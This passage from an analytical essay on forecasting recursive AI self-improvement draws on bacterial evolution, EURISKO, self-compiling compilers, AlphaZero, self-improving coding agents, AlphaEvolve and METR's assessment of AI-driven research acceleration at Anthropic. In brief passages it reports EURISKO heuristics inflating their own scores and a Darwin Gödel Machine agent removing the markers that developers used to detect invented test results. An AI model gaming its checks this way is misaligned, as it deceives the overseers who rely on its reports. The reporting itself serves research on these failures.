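Evidence from hominids comes from one lineage and an uncertain fossil record. Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment instead follows twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from the same ancestor and kept in flasks under constant conditions. The populations go through about 6.6 generations a day. Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later grow them in competition with one another, and they measure fitness as the ratio of the two competing strains' growth rates.

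Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of data. One levels off at a fitness 1.70 times the ancestor's. (Biologists call this curve "hyperbolic", although it is nothing like the hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity.) The other is a power law with no ceiling:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The power law fitted better. When they used only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later ones accurately, while the levelling-off curve predicted too little improvement.

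*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested both equations with more than 1,100 new competitions, using nine of the populations.

| | Fitness at 40,000 generations | Fitness at 60,000 generations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling-off curve | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.3% |
| Power law | 1.66 | 1.72 | 3.9% |
| Observed | | | 5.1% |

Slowing progress is therefore poor evidence of a nearby ceiling, but progress without a ceiling can be very slow. According to the power law, the bacteria needed about 14,000 generations, or six years, to become 50 per cent fitter than their ancestor, and will need about 286,000 generations, or 119 years, to become twice as fit. In the notation of the research law, β is 1/0.095, or about 10.5, so progress slows more sharply than it does for corn seeds, where β is 7.

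The slowdown has two likely causes. Beneficial mutations help less in bacteria that are already fit, and lines with different beneficial mutations compete, so some of these mutations disappear. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* adds that fitness rose in steps during the first 2,000 generations because single mutations had large effects. A forecaster with data from only that period would have seen a series of jumps.

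Differences in environment may explain why these results seem to contradict the argument from hominids. Conditions in the flasks stayed the same, whereas hominids' tools, rivals and companions changed along with their brains and could create new uses for intelligence. Steady returns over hominid history may therefore have depended on a supply of new problems, as well as on how hard brains are to improve.

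Several bacterial populations also changed the process that was improving them by evolving much higher mutation rates. They gained fitness faster, as a model by Wiser and colleagues had predicted, but their gains still slowed over time. This feedback loop is weak because more mutations speed up the search for helpful ones without making any one mutation more likely to help.

The smooth curve leaves out the most surprising event, when one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the flasks that the others can't use. Lenski and colleagues excluded that population because their standard test no longer worked on it. An AI benchmark could similarly show steady progress while missing a system that had gained an ability the benchmark doesn't test.

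*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) reanalysed the competitions by measuring fitness per daily growth cycle instead of per generation. This changed the ranking of the populations at almost every date, but not the long-term trend. Short records are less informative about the trend. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* found that a power law was the most probable model for 66 yeast strains over about 500 generations, but did not reject any of the alternative models.

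### A hyperbolic curve in the fossil record

Marine fossils seem to give the opposite result. In *Phanerozoic marine biodiversity follows a hyperbolic trend* (2007), Alexander Markov and Andrey Korotayev found that a hyperbolic curve fitted counts of marine animal genera over about 540 million years better than an exponential curve or one that levels off. They proposed a feedback loop in which more genera make ecological communities more complex, and complex communities support further diversity. They compared this with the loop between population and ideas in human history.

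The fit gives little information about speed. If the number of genera rose tenfold over 540 million years on a curve with p = 2, the curve would reach infinity about 60 million years from now.

A more basic objection is that the acceleration may come from how palaeontologists count. Younger rocks are more plentiful and better studied, so they yield more genera even if diversity has not changed. *Phanerozoic Trends in the Global Diversity of Marine Invertebrates* (Alroy et al., 2008) corrected records of 3.5 million specimens for uneven sampling and found a modest rise in diversity, with no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous period. Diversity in the past 23 million years was less than twice its level in the middle of the Palaeozoic era, more than 300 million years earlier. The steep rise reappeared only with older counting methods. Mass extinctions are a further problem, because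 the hyperbolic curve treats them as interruptions to an underlying trend. With one fossil record and several large interruptions, a good fit is weak evidence for the proposed feedback.

### Judging a biological precedent

To decide how much weight to give such cases, a forecaster can ask whether the process produced something that improved the process itself, what selection favoured, and how many independent cases there are.

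| Evidence | Did the product improve the process? | What selection favoured | Independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hominid brains | Mainly through culture, since mutation stayed random | Reproduction, including success against rivals | One lineage |
| Human culture | Yes, because knowledge helps people teach and invent | Skills that people chose to copy | One runaway case |
| *E. coli* | Slightly, through higher mutation rates | Growth in an unchanging flask | Twelve populations with one ancestor |
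| Marine genera | Perhaps, if complex communities support more genera | No single ability | One fossil record |

The bacteria provide the best-measured exponent but hardly form a feedback loop. Culture is the closest match to AI research, but it is a single case with no agreed unit of progress. Neither provides an exponent that a forecaster could use directly in a model of AI. Where a process's output did not improve the process itself, the data can still show how quickly gains get harder under outside pressure. To apply that result to a closed loop, a forecaster must separately assume how much the output would add to the effort.

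Evidence from human evolution is also subject to a selection effect, because only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how it happened. Yudkowsky illustrates this with people who each have five hours to pick five locks, when each lock takes longer than that on average. A few get lucky and open all five. For them, a lock that usually takes a hundred hours appears to take no longer than one that usually takes ten, and the successes are spread fairly evenly over the five hours. Some steps in the evolution of intelligence could likewise have been very difficult without appearing so in Earth's history.

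Such steps should usually be far apart in time. If evolution had to pass five of them in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than five million years is about 0.6 per cent, so the evolution of modern humans from *Australopithecus* is unlikely to have included one. For the fifty million years or so from mouse-like ancestors to humans, the chance is about 6 per cent. This selection effect is therefore a much better reason to doubt that intelligence evolves easily from scratch than to doubt the pace of its last stages.

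Forecasters introduce another bias if they estimate the strength of the loop from humans alone. Apes, dolphins and other large-brained animals evolved without a human-like runaway, so forecasters who leave them out will overstate how readily such loops start.

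## Using earlier programs and tools that improved themselves

Engineers have built feedback loops on purpose, in programs that rewrote their own rules, compilers that translate their own source code, and software that designs the chips it runs on. These loops resemble AI research more than brains or bacteria do, and some of their developers recorded how much a round of improvement added. None of the loops led to runaway improvement. The lessons for forecasting depend on what each one fed back into itself and what stopped its gains.

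### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO to get past the limits of AM, his 1976 program for exploring elementary mathematics. AM worked from 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying a more general version of a concept that has very few examples. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers and then ran out of productive things to try, because it could not invent heuristics for the new fields it had opened up. Lenat therefore designed EURISKO to explore heuristics as well. Its heuristics could modify other heuristics and create new ones, and the program recorded how well each one did.

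Lenat (1983) reports one round of this loop in EURISKO, a program he started with about 50 mathematical heuristics. After 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics, a gain of 22 per cent. If the new heuristics had been as productive as the old ones, the stock would have doubled about every ten weeks of machine time. But EURISKO found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, perhaps because mathematicians had already explored both thoroughly.

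EURISKO did much better at Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. It changed fleet designs, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into heuristics that guided the next changes. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports about 10,000 battles. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO won the American national tournament in 1981 with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons.

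The organisers then changed the rules to close the loopholes EURISKO had found. Many of its specific design rules became useless, but more general ones, such as a preference for nearly extreme designs, still worked. EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. This second win is the best evidence that the program had become better at designing fleets and had not just found one good fleet.

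Lenat took part in EURISKO's self-improvement throughout. About every 12 hours of machine time, he removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He assigned 60 per cent of the credit for the win to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

EURISKO could also raise its own ratings without improving. One heuristic quickly earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could change any safeguard in the code, so Lenat eventually stopped them from changing a small part of the program. He had hoped that EURISKO would improve the code that controlled its search, but its attempts always produced bugs.

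Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, trace the main difficulty to how the programs represented ideas. AM made discoveries by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, a small change to a two-line definition often produced another meaningful concept. As AM went on, its definitions grew to half a page, and changing them rarely produced anything useful. Many heuristics were more than a page long, and altering one almost always made it useless or harmful.

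Lenat solved this by splitting heuristics into many small parts. As the average part shrank from 60 lines of code to 3, useful changes became common again. The redesign took years, and people did much of it, although EURISKO eventually proposed some new kinds of parts. EURISKO's self-improvement therefore depended on occasional human work that the program could barely do.

The early promise did not last. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) observes that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed AM. By then Lenat had turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) argues that a learning program must start with a large body of knowledge. Current language models have one, so EURISKO's failure is weaker evidence about them than about programs that start with a few dozen rules.

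### Compilers and chip-design software

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. Many compilers can compile themselves. If programmers improve how such a compiler optimises code, running it on its own source produces a faster compiler. The gain stops after one round because the faster compiler produces the same instructions, only sooner. The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, uses this fact to check for bugs. An older compiler builds the new one, the new one builds a copy of itself, and that copy builds another. The last two must be identical, so any difference indicates a bug.

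Further progress has to come from people, and faster compilers help them only a little. Suppose compiler writers spend 10 per cent of their time waiting for compilers to run. Making the compiler 1 per cent faster would then add about 0.1 per cent to research effort, so returns to research would have to exceed 10 for the loop to sustain itself.

The computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compiler optimisation double the speed of programs only every 18 years. He assumed that turning on all of a compiler's optimisations made typical programs about four times as fast, and that this was the result of 36 years of research. Two doublings in 36 years is a gain of about 3.9 per cent a year. Scott's *On Proebsting's Law* dates the observation to 1998 and contrasts it with Moore's law. Over 25 years, Proebsting's rate gives a 2.6-fold improvement, whereas doubling every two years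 gives about 5,800-fold.

According to a later blog post, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), which shares its title with Scott's paper, Proebsting suggested that research on programmer productivity might be more worthwhile. His estimate leaves out gains in programmer productivity. Compilers also freed people from writing machine instructions by hand, which probably did more for later software than the fourfold speedup.

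Chip-design software is part of a longer feedback loop, in which each generation of chips runs the software that engineers use to design the next. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives this as an example of feedback that did not lead to runaway growth. One reason is that the design task grew along with the computers. A chip with twice as many transistors takes at least twice as much work to arrange and check, so a computer twice as fast at best keeps the design time from rising. The factory delays described earlier also slow this loop.

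Google's AlphaChip is a more direct example of feedback. This AI system arranges blocks of circuitry on TPUs, the chips Google uses to train its AI models. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaChip had laid out 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive versions of the TPU, with wiring about 3, 4.5 and 6 per cent shorter than in human layouts. The gains grew with each version, but slightly shorter wires in some parts of a chip do little for its overall speed. Outside researchers have also disputed AlphaChip's advantage over conventional tools.

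### Self-play in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search through possible continuations uses those suggestions to choose a better move than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, which makes the next search stronger.

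The search adds a lot of playing strength in each round. In AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go, search raised the finished network's rating from 3,055 Elo points to 5,185. Self-play worked because the program always had a stronger version of itself to learn from, and the rules of the game determined every result without error.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess engine, after four hours of training, or 300,000 of its 700,000 steps. Progress was much slower after that. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the finished system won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, an advantage of about 50 Elo points. Part of the slowdown is due to chess itself, because strong players draw most of their games no matter how much better one of them becomes.

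The size of its network also limited how well AlphaGo Zero could play. It reached its highest rating in a second run, for which DeepMind's researchers supplied a network twice as deep and enough compute to train it for 40 days instead of three. AlphaZero improved its play but not its learning algorithm, so it is better evidence about how quickly a system can master a task with perfect feedback than about AI doing research.

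### Language models that rewrite their own software

The *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) applied self-improvement to the software around a language model. It starts with an "improver", a short program that asks the model for better versions of some code and keeps the best one. STOP then has the improver work on its own code. It scores each new version by how much that version improves solutions to other tasks, and the winner becomes the next improver:

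I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, û is the score and L is the language model. Average scores rose over several rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. L is the same in every round, so the gains end when it can't produce a better improver.

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) let coding agents (language models with tools for writing and running software) edit their own code. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change helps. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version tests each new agent on programming problems. It also keeps an archive of many earlier agents, because changes to a mediocre agent may eventually produce an excellent one.

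After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents didn't become better improvers. The SWE-bench score still reached about 39 per cent, which suggests that feedback accounted for about 11 of the 30 points gained. That share is uncertain, because each score comes from 200 problems and has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. Without the archive, the score reached only about 23 per cent, so keeping a variety of agents mattered more than improving the agent that made the changes.

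Like EURISKO, the system sometimes cheated. When its developers tried to stop agents from reporting invented results for tests they had not run, one agent removed the markers that the developers used to detect invented results.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reviews several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because the agents with the highest scores are not always the best at producing better ones. Its developers reported higher scores than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, using less than half the processor time. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a problem. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it solved about 77 per cent of the problems in a checked version of SWE-bench, compared with about 74 per cent for the simple agent it starts from. Improved tools seem to add less when the model is better, although both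 scores were also closer to the benchmark's ceiling.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) applies "comparative evolution" to self-improving coding agents. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites KernelFoundry and K-Search, two 2026 systems that write kernels, the small programs that do the heaviest calculations on AI chips. Faster kernels can make the next model cheaper to train, which a better coding agent does not do by itself.

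### AlphaEvolve and a 1 per cent saving

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the clearest published case of a language-model system that sped up the training of the models it runs on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer first supplies instructions, initial code and an evaluator that scores results. AlphaEvolve then picks earlier programs from a database, uses language models to modify them, runs the new versions and adds the best correct ones to the database. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses of AlphaEvolve at every level of computing, including data-centre scheduling, circuit design, kernels and compiler-generated code.

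DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5 per cent of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would therefore save only about 4 per cent more.

The loop gain shows what the 1 per cent saving adds to later rounds. Suppose, generously, that the same saving applies to every experiment, so that Google can run 1 per cent more of them. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, effort rises by 0.67 per cent. With the returns to research of 0.96 from that estimate,

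loop gain = 0.96 × 0.67 ≈ 0.64

The initial 1 per cent gain eventually leads to another 0.64 per cent, which leads to 0.41 per cent, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8 per cent. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, a gain of that size equals about ten days of ordinary progress.

Most of the gain from the extra effort would also arrive slowly. Over the next six months, that effort would add about 0.35 per cent to efficiency if λ is 1, while ordinary research would add 67 per cent.

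Savings of this kind could matter much more if they recurred and grew. Six rounds that each save 1 per cent cut training time by 6 per cent in total. If the savings instead doubled each round, from 1 per cent to 32 per cent, six rounds would cut it by half. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that feeding them into the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. A forecaster needs figures from several successive versions to tell whether the savings are growing.

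People still do much of the work between AlphaEvolve runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months learning to specify mathematical problems so that AlphaEvolve would produce valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one. The researchers first designed a test environment, tried a small run, and worked out why the results were worse on data that AlphaEvolve had not optimised for. They then started a larger run and fixed new computing bottlenecks.

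### Whether stalling is normal

Every loop left something important unchanged, though not always for the same reason.

| Loop | What it fed back | What it could not change | What the next advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Heuristics | Its control code | Lenat's pruning and a new way to represent heuristics |
| Self-compiling compilers | A faster compiler | Their optimisation methods | New methods from programmers |
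| Chip-design software | Faster computers | The manufacturing process | New designs and factories |
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Its learning algorithm and network size | A larger network or a better algorithm |
| STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine | Better agent software | The language model | A better model |
| AlphaEvolve | Cheaper training | The problem and the evaluator | Human problem-setting and another training run |

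*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that feedback processes normally stall. Teachers train other teachers without teaching ability growing explosively, and companies reinvest their profits in research without taking over the world. In the essay's example, a manufacturer spends $5 million to make a process that costs $10 million a year 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover its money and can't use the savings to fund ever faster progress. The essay predicts that AI will meet similar limits as improvements become harder to find and experiments compete for scarce chips.

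The opposing argument is that none of these systems could do all of the research needed to improve themselves. A compiler can't invent an optimisation and AlphaZero can't redesign its network, so their plateaus show only how much a system can gain when one part of the loop improves and the rest stays fixed. An AI system that could also redesign representations, choose problems, build evaluators and train its successor need not plateau at the same points.

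Self-compilation and AlphaZero made most of the gains available in the part they could change, which supports the view that narrow loops normally stall. EURISKO and AlphaEvolve needed people for tasks that a more capable system might do, so their limits are weaker evidence about a fully automated loop. But such a loop might still face other limits, like the months needed for a training run.

The second explanation could account for any failure unless it also leads to a testable prediction. If missing abilities were the main problem, loops should keep improving for longer as AI takes over more of the steps in the table's last column. There is some evidence that they do, since EURISKO's changes to its control code always failed, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edited their own software successfully for 80 rounds. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, AI work on training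 algorithms, rather than routine coding, would be a sign that AI's contribution to research was about to grow sharply. AlphaEvolve's kernel is a narrow example of such work. Stronger evidence would be a series of models in which each one contributed a larger improvement to the next without a matching rise in staff or compute.

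## Measuring the loop inside AI companies

AI companies can observe the loop while it runs because they know how fast their models improve, how many staff and chips they use, and how much work they have handed to AI. Outsiders see only part of this. No single measurement gives the loop gain, so a forecaster has to combine evidence from trials and surveys on how much AI helps with research work with capability scores that track how fast models improve.

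### Trials of developer speed

Randomised trials give the cleanest evidence on whether AI speeds up work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

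METR began a larger trial later that year and published an update in February 2026. Among developers who had returned from the first trial, tasks took about 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Among new recruits, tasks took about 4 per cent less time, and the interval again included zero. METR suspected that AI saved more time than these figures suggest. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most.

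This problem gets worse as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. The trials also tested only coding on open-source projects, which is just part of what an AI company's researchers do. They show that early 2025 is a reasonable baseline at which to treat AI's help as close to zero, and that developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

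### Surveys, code and the share of work that AI leads

Staff at AI companies report far larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported productivity gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold in a 2026 METR survey of technical workers, and of about 4-fold in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks. By autumn 2026, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate, which came from informal Slack polls and interviews, was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

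METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions' framing could have influenced the answers. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

But staff could be right about a 12-fold gain in their own productivity even if the company's progress only doubled. If labour makes up a third of research effort and compute the rest, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, 12 times as much labour multiplies research effort by 2.3 when the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, and by only 1.4 when it is 0.5.

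Code volume is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. To illustrate this kind of argument roughly, suppose that output depends on code with a weight of one third and on everything else with a weight of two thirds. Eight times the code then gives 8^(1/3), or 2, times the output. The conclusion depends on each new line being worth as much as an old one. AI can produce long-winded code, and people ask for less valuable code when it takes them almost no effort. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

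Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If Claude's 26 per cent took no human time and Claude helped with nothing else, the staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much as before. The index is more useful for identifying which tasks still need people than for measuring speed.

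Anthropic's data is a poor basis for extrapolation. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a projection from it that reaches near-full automation by the end of 2027. But a few months of rapid growth from a very low share is weak evidence about the last tasks, which could be the hardest to automate and would then limit everything else.

Cunningham and colleagues also collected two other figures that measure research more directly. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't move that much scarce compute to them unless it expected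 them to be useful, but the increase also shows that part of any speedup comes from using more AI labour.

### Whether capability scores have sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If the loop is getting stronger, scores should rise by more points per year, unless something else slows them down.

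AI capabilities have improved faster, but not only because of AI research assistants. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability, using data from 2023 onward. Three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used one line for models without reasoning training and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. People invented reasoning training before AI did much research, so scores can accelerate without any feedback loop.

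The estimated size of the acceleration depends heavily on where the analyst places the break in the trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports the results after Anthropic added Mythos Preview to its own version of the index. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points, or 4.28-fold. Mythos Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6, so the higher figure mostly describes the jump between two models rather than a trend.

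Anyone who adds a company's internal models to a trend should also date every model the same way. A company finishes training a model months before the public would see it, so mixing training dates with release dates distorts the growth rate. Suppose that scores rise 29 points between two models released 15 months apart. If the analyst dates the newer model by the end of its training, three months before release, but the older one by its release, growth appears to be 29 points a year instead of 23.

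### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough look inside a company so far. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

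METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. Thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it could examine. The material included:

- scores of unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- the history of efficiency in pretraining (a model's initial training on large amounts of data) and in the later training by trial and error
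- headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents
- surveys, code counts and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

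METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9, so AI would have multiplied progress by about 1.6. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the pace without it would be about 1.45 times the old one, and AI would have multiplied progress by about 1.3. Both multipliers are lower than the headline suggests.

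Most of the help came from AI assisting people. METR saw signs that work done by AI alone would soon matter more. It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it was not confident in its latest view.

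The public can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. METR was free to say where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, which is a safeguard, but outsiders still have to take the attribution of the speedup to AI largely on trust.

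A second METR publication shows how much a company's wording can hide. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Forecasters should ask companies for an estimate with a range, since "below 2" could mean 1.1 or 1.97.

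### What could make the acceleration look too large

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for acceleration, and rerunning the old models on the current tests would help show which is right.

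The baseline is also weak because it covers time both before and after reasoning models arrived. If these models improve two to three times as fast as earlier ones, as Epoch AI found, and account for half of the baseline period and all of the time since, then the average baseline rate is 1.5 to 2 times the old rate and the recent rate is 2 to 3 times the old rate. That alone would make recent progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, even if AI did nothing to speed up research. The one-off jump that came with reasoning models would reduce this effect by making the baseline steeper. The estimate fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025, and it makes the lower part of METR's range more plausible.

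AI companies can also train models most effectively on well-specified tasks, because a program can mark millions of attempts. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caution that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar split within AI research. In recent system cards, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems. If research depends on skills like complex debugging, scores could improve twice as fast while the feedback loop gained much less.

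The direction of METR's finding is better supported than its size, because the interviews, code counts, spending on AI labour and scores all moved the same way and have different weaknesses.

### Calibrating the loop gain

None of these figures is a loop gain. Cunningham and colleagues used published numbers for the loop's three links to try to calculate whether it could sustain itself. The links are the returns to research, the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and the elasticity of research effort to capability.

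They use 1 for the returns to research, because algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year and so do the staff and compute that produce it (ln 3 / ln 3 = 1).

The elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. The number looks large because Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the ECI score. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to that score, and a doubling adds about 4.5.

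Gaining one ECI point therefore takes about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent, more algorithmic efficiency. With returns of 1, that takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. To meet this threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research as a whole 15 per cent more productive.

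To estimate the actual rise, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed, and end at Opus 4.8, 16 points higher. They take the 4-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview as the total effect:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point

loop gain ≈ 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

Each input has a different weakness. The result is about 0.6, which is below the threshold even though they consider the 4-fold gain very likely too high.

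The estimate of returns to research is calculated from a 2024 efficiency estimate, total headcount instead of the number of researchers, and growth in the world's stock of AI chips instead of the chips used for experiments. It also assumes steady growth and leaves out the compute used to run AI researchers, though OpenAI's 100-fold increase casts doubt on both choices.

The figure of 6.5 is the slope of ECI scores against training compute. It applies to algorithms only if better algorithms and more compute raise scores in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on that by finding that many algorithmic gains depend on scale. Still, the slope implies a yearly gain close to the 15.5 points that Anthropic's models averaged before the acceleration. Training compute has grown 4-fold to 5-fold a year, which adds about 10 points at this slope, and tripling efficiency adds about 7, for a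 total of 17.

The productivity gain is the weakest input. It comes from a survey and reflects people's impressions of their own work, but the formula needs the rise in total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that total effort rises by less, since labour is only part of what research needs. They also spread the gain evenly over 16 points, although most of it probably came late.

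| Change to the calibration | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Staff gain is 2-fold instead of 4-fold | 0.3 |
| The 4-fold gain applies to labour, which is a third of research effort | 0.2 |
| Both of these changes | 0.1 |
| The whole 4-fold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |

In the row with tenfold growth, the loop gain falls back to about 0.7 if the slope is lowered until the predicted growth matches the trend before the acceleration. At a slope of 6.5, tenfold efficiency growth would add 15 points a year by itself and 25 with compute, far above that trend. The row with a late gain is a more serious concern, because the average since early 2025 could be well below 1 while the present value is close to 1.

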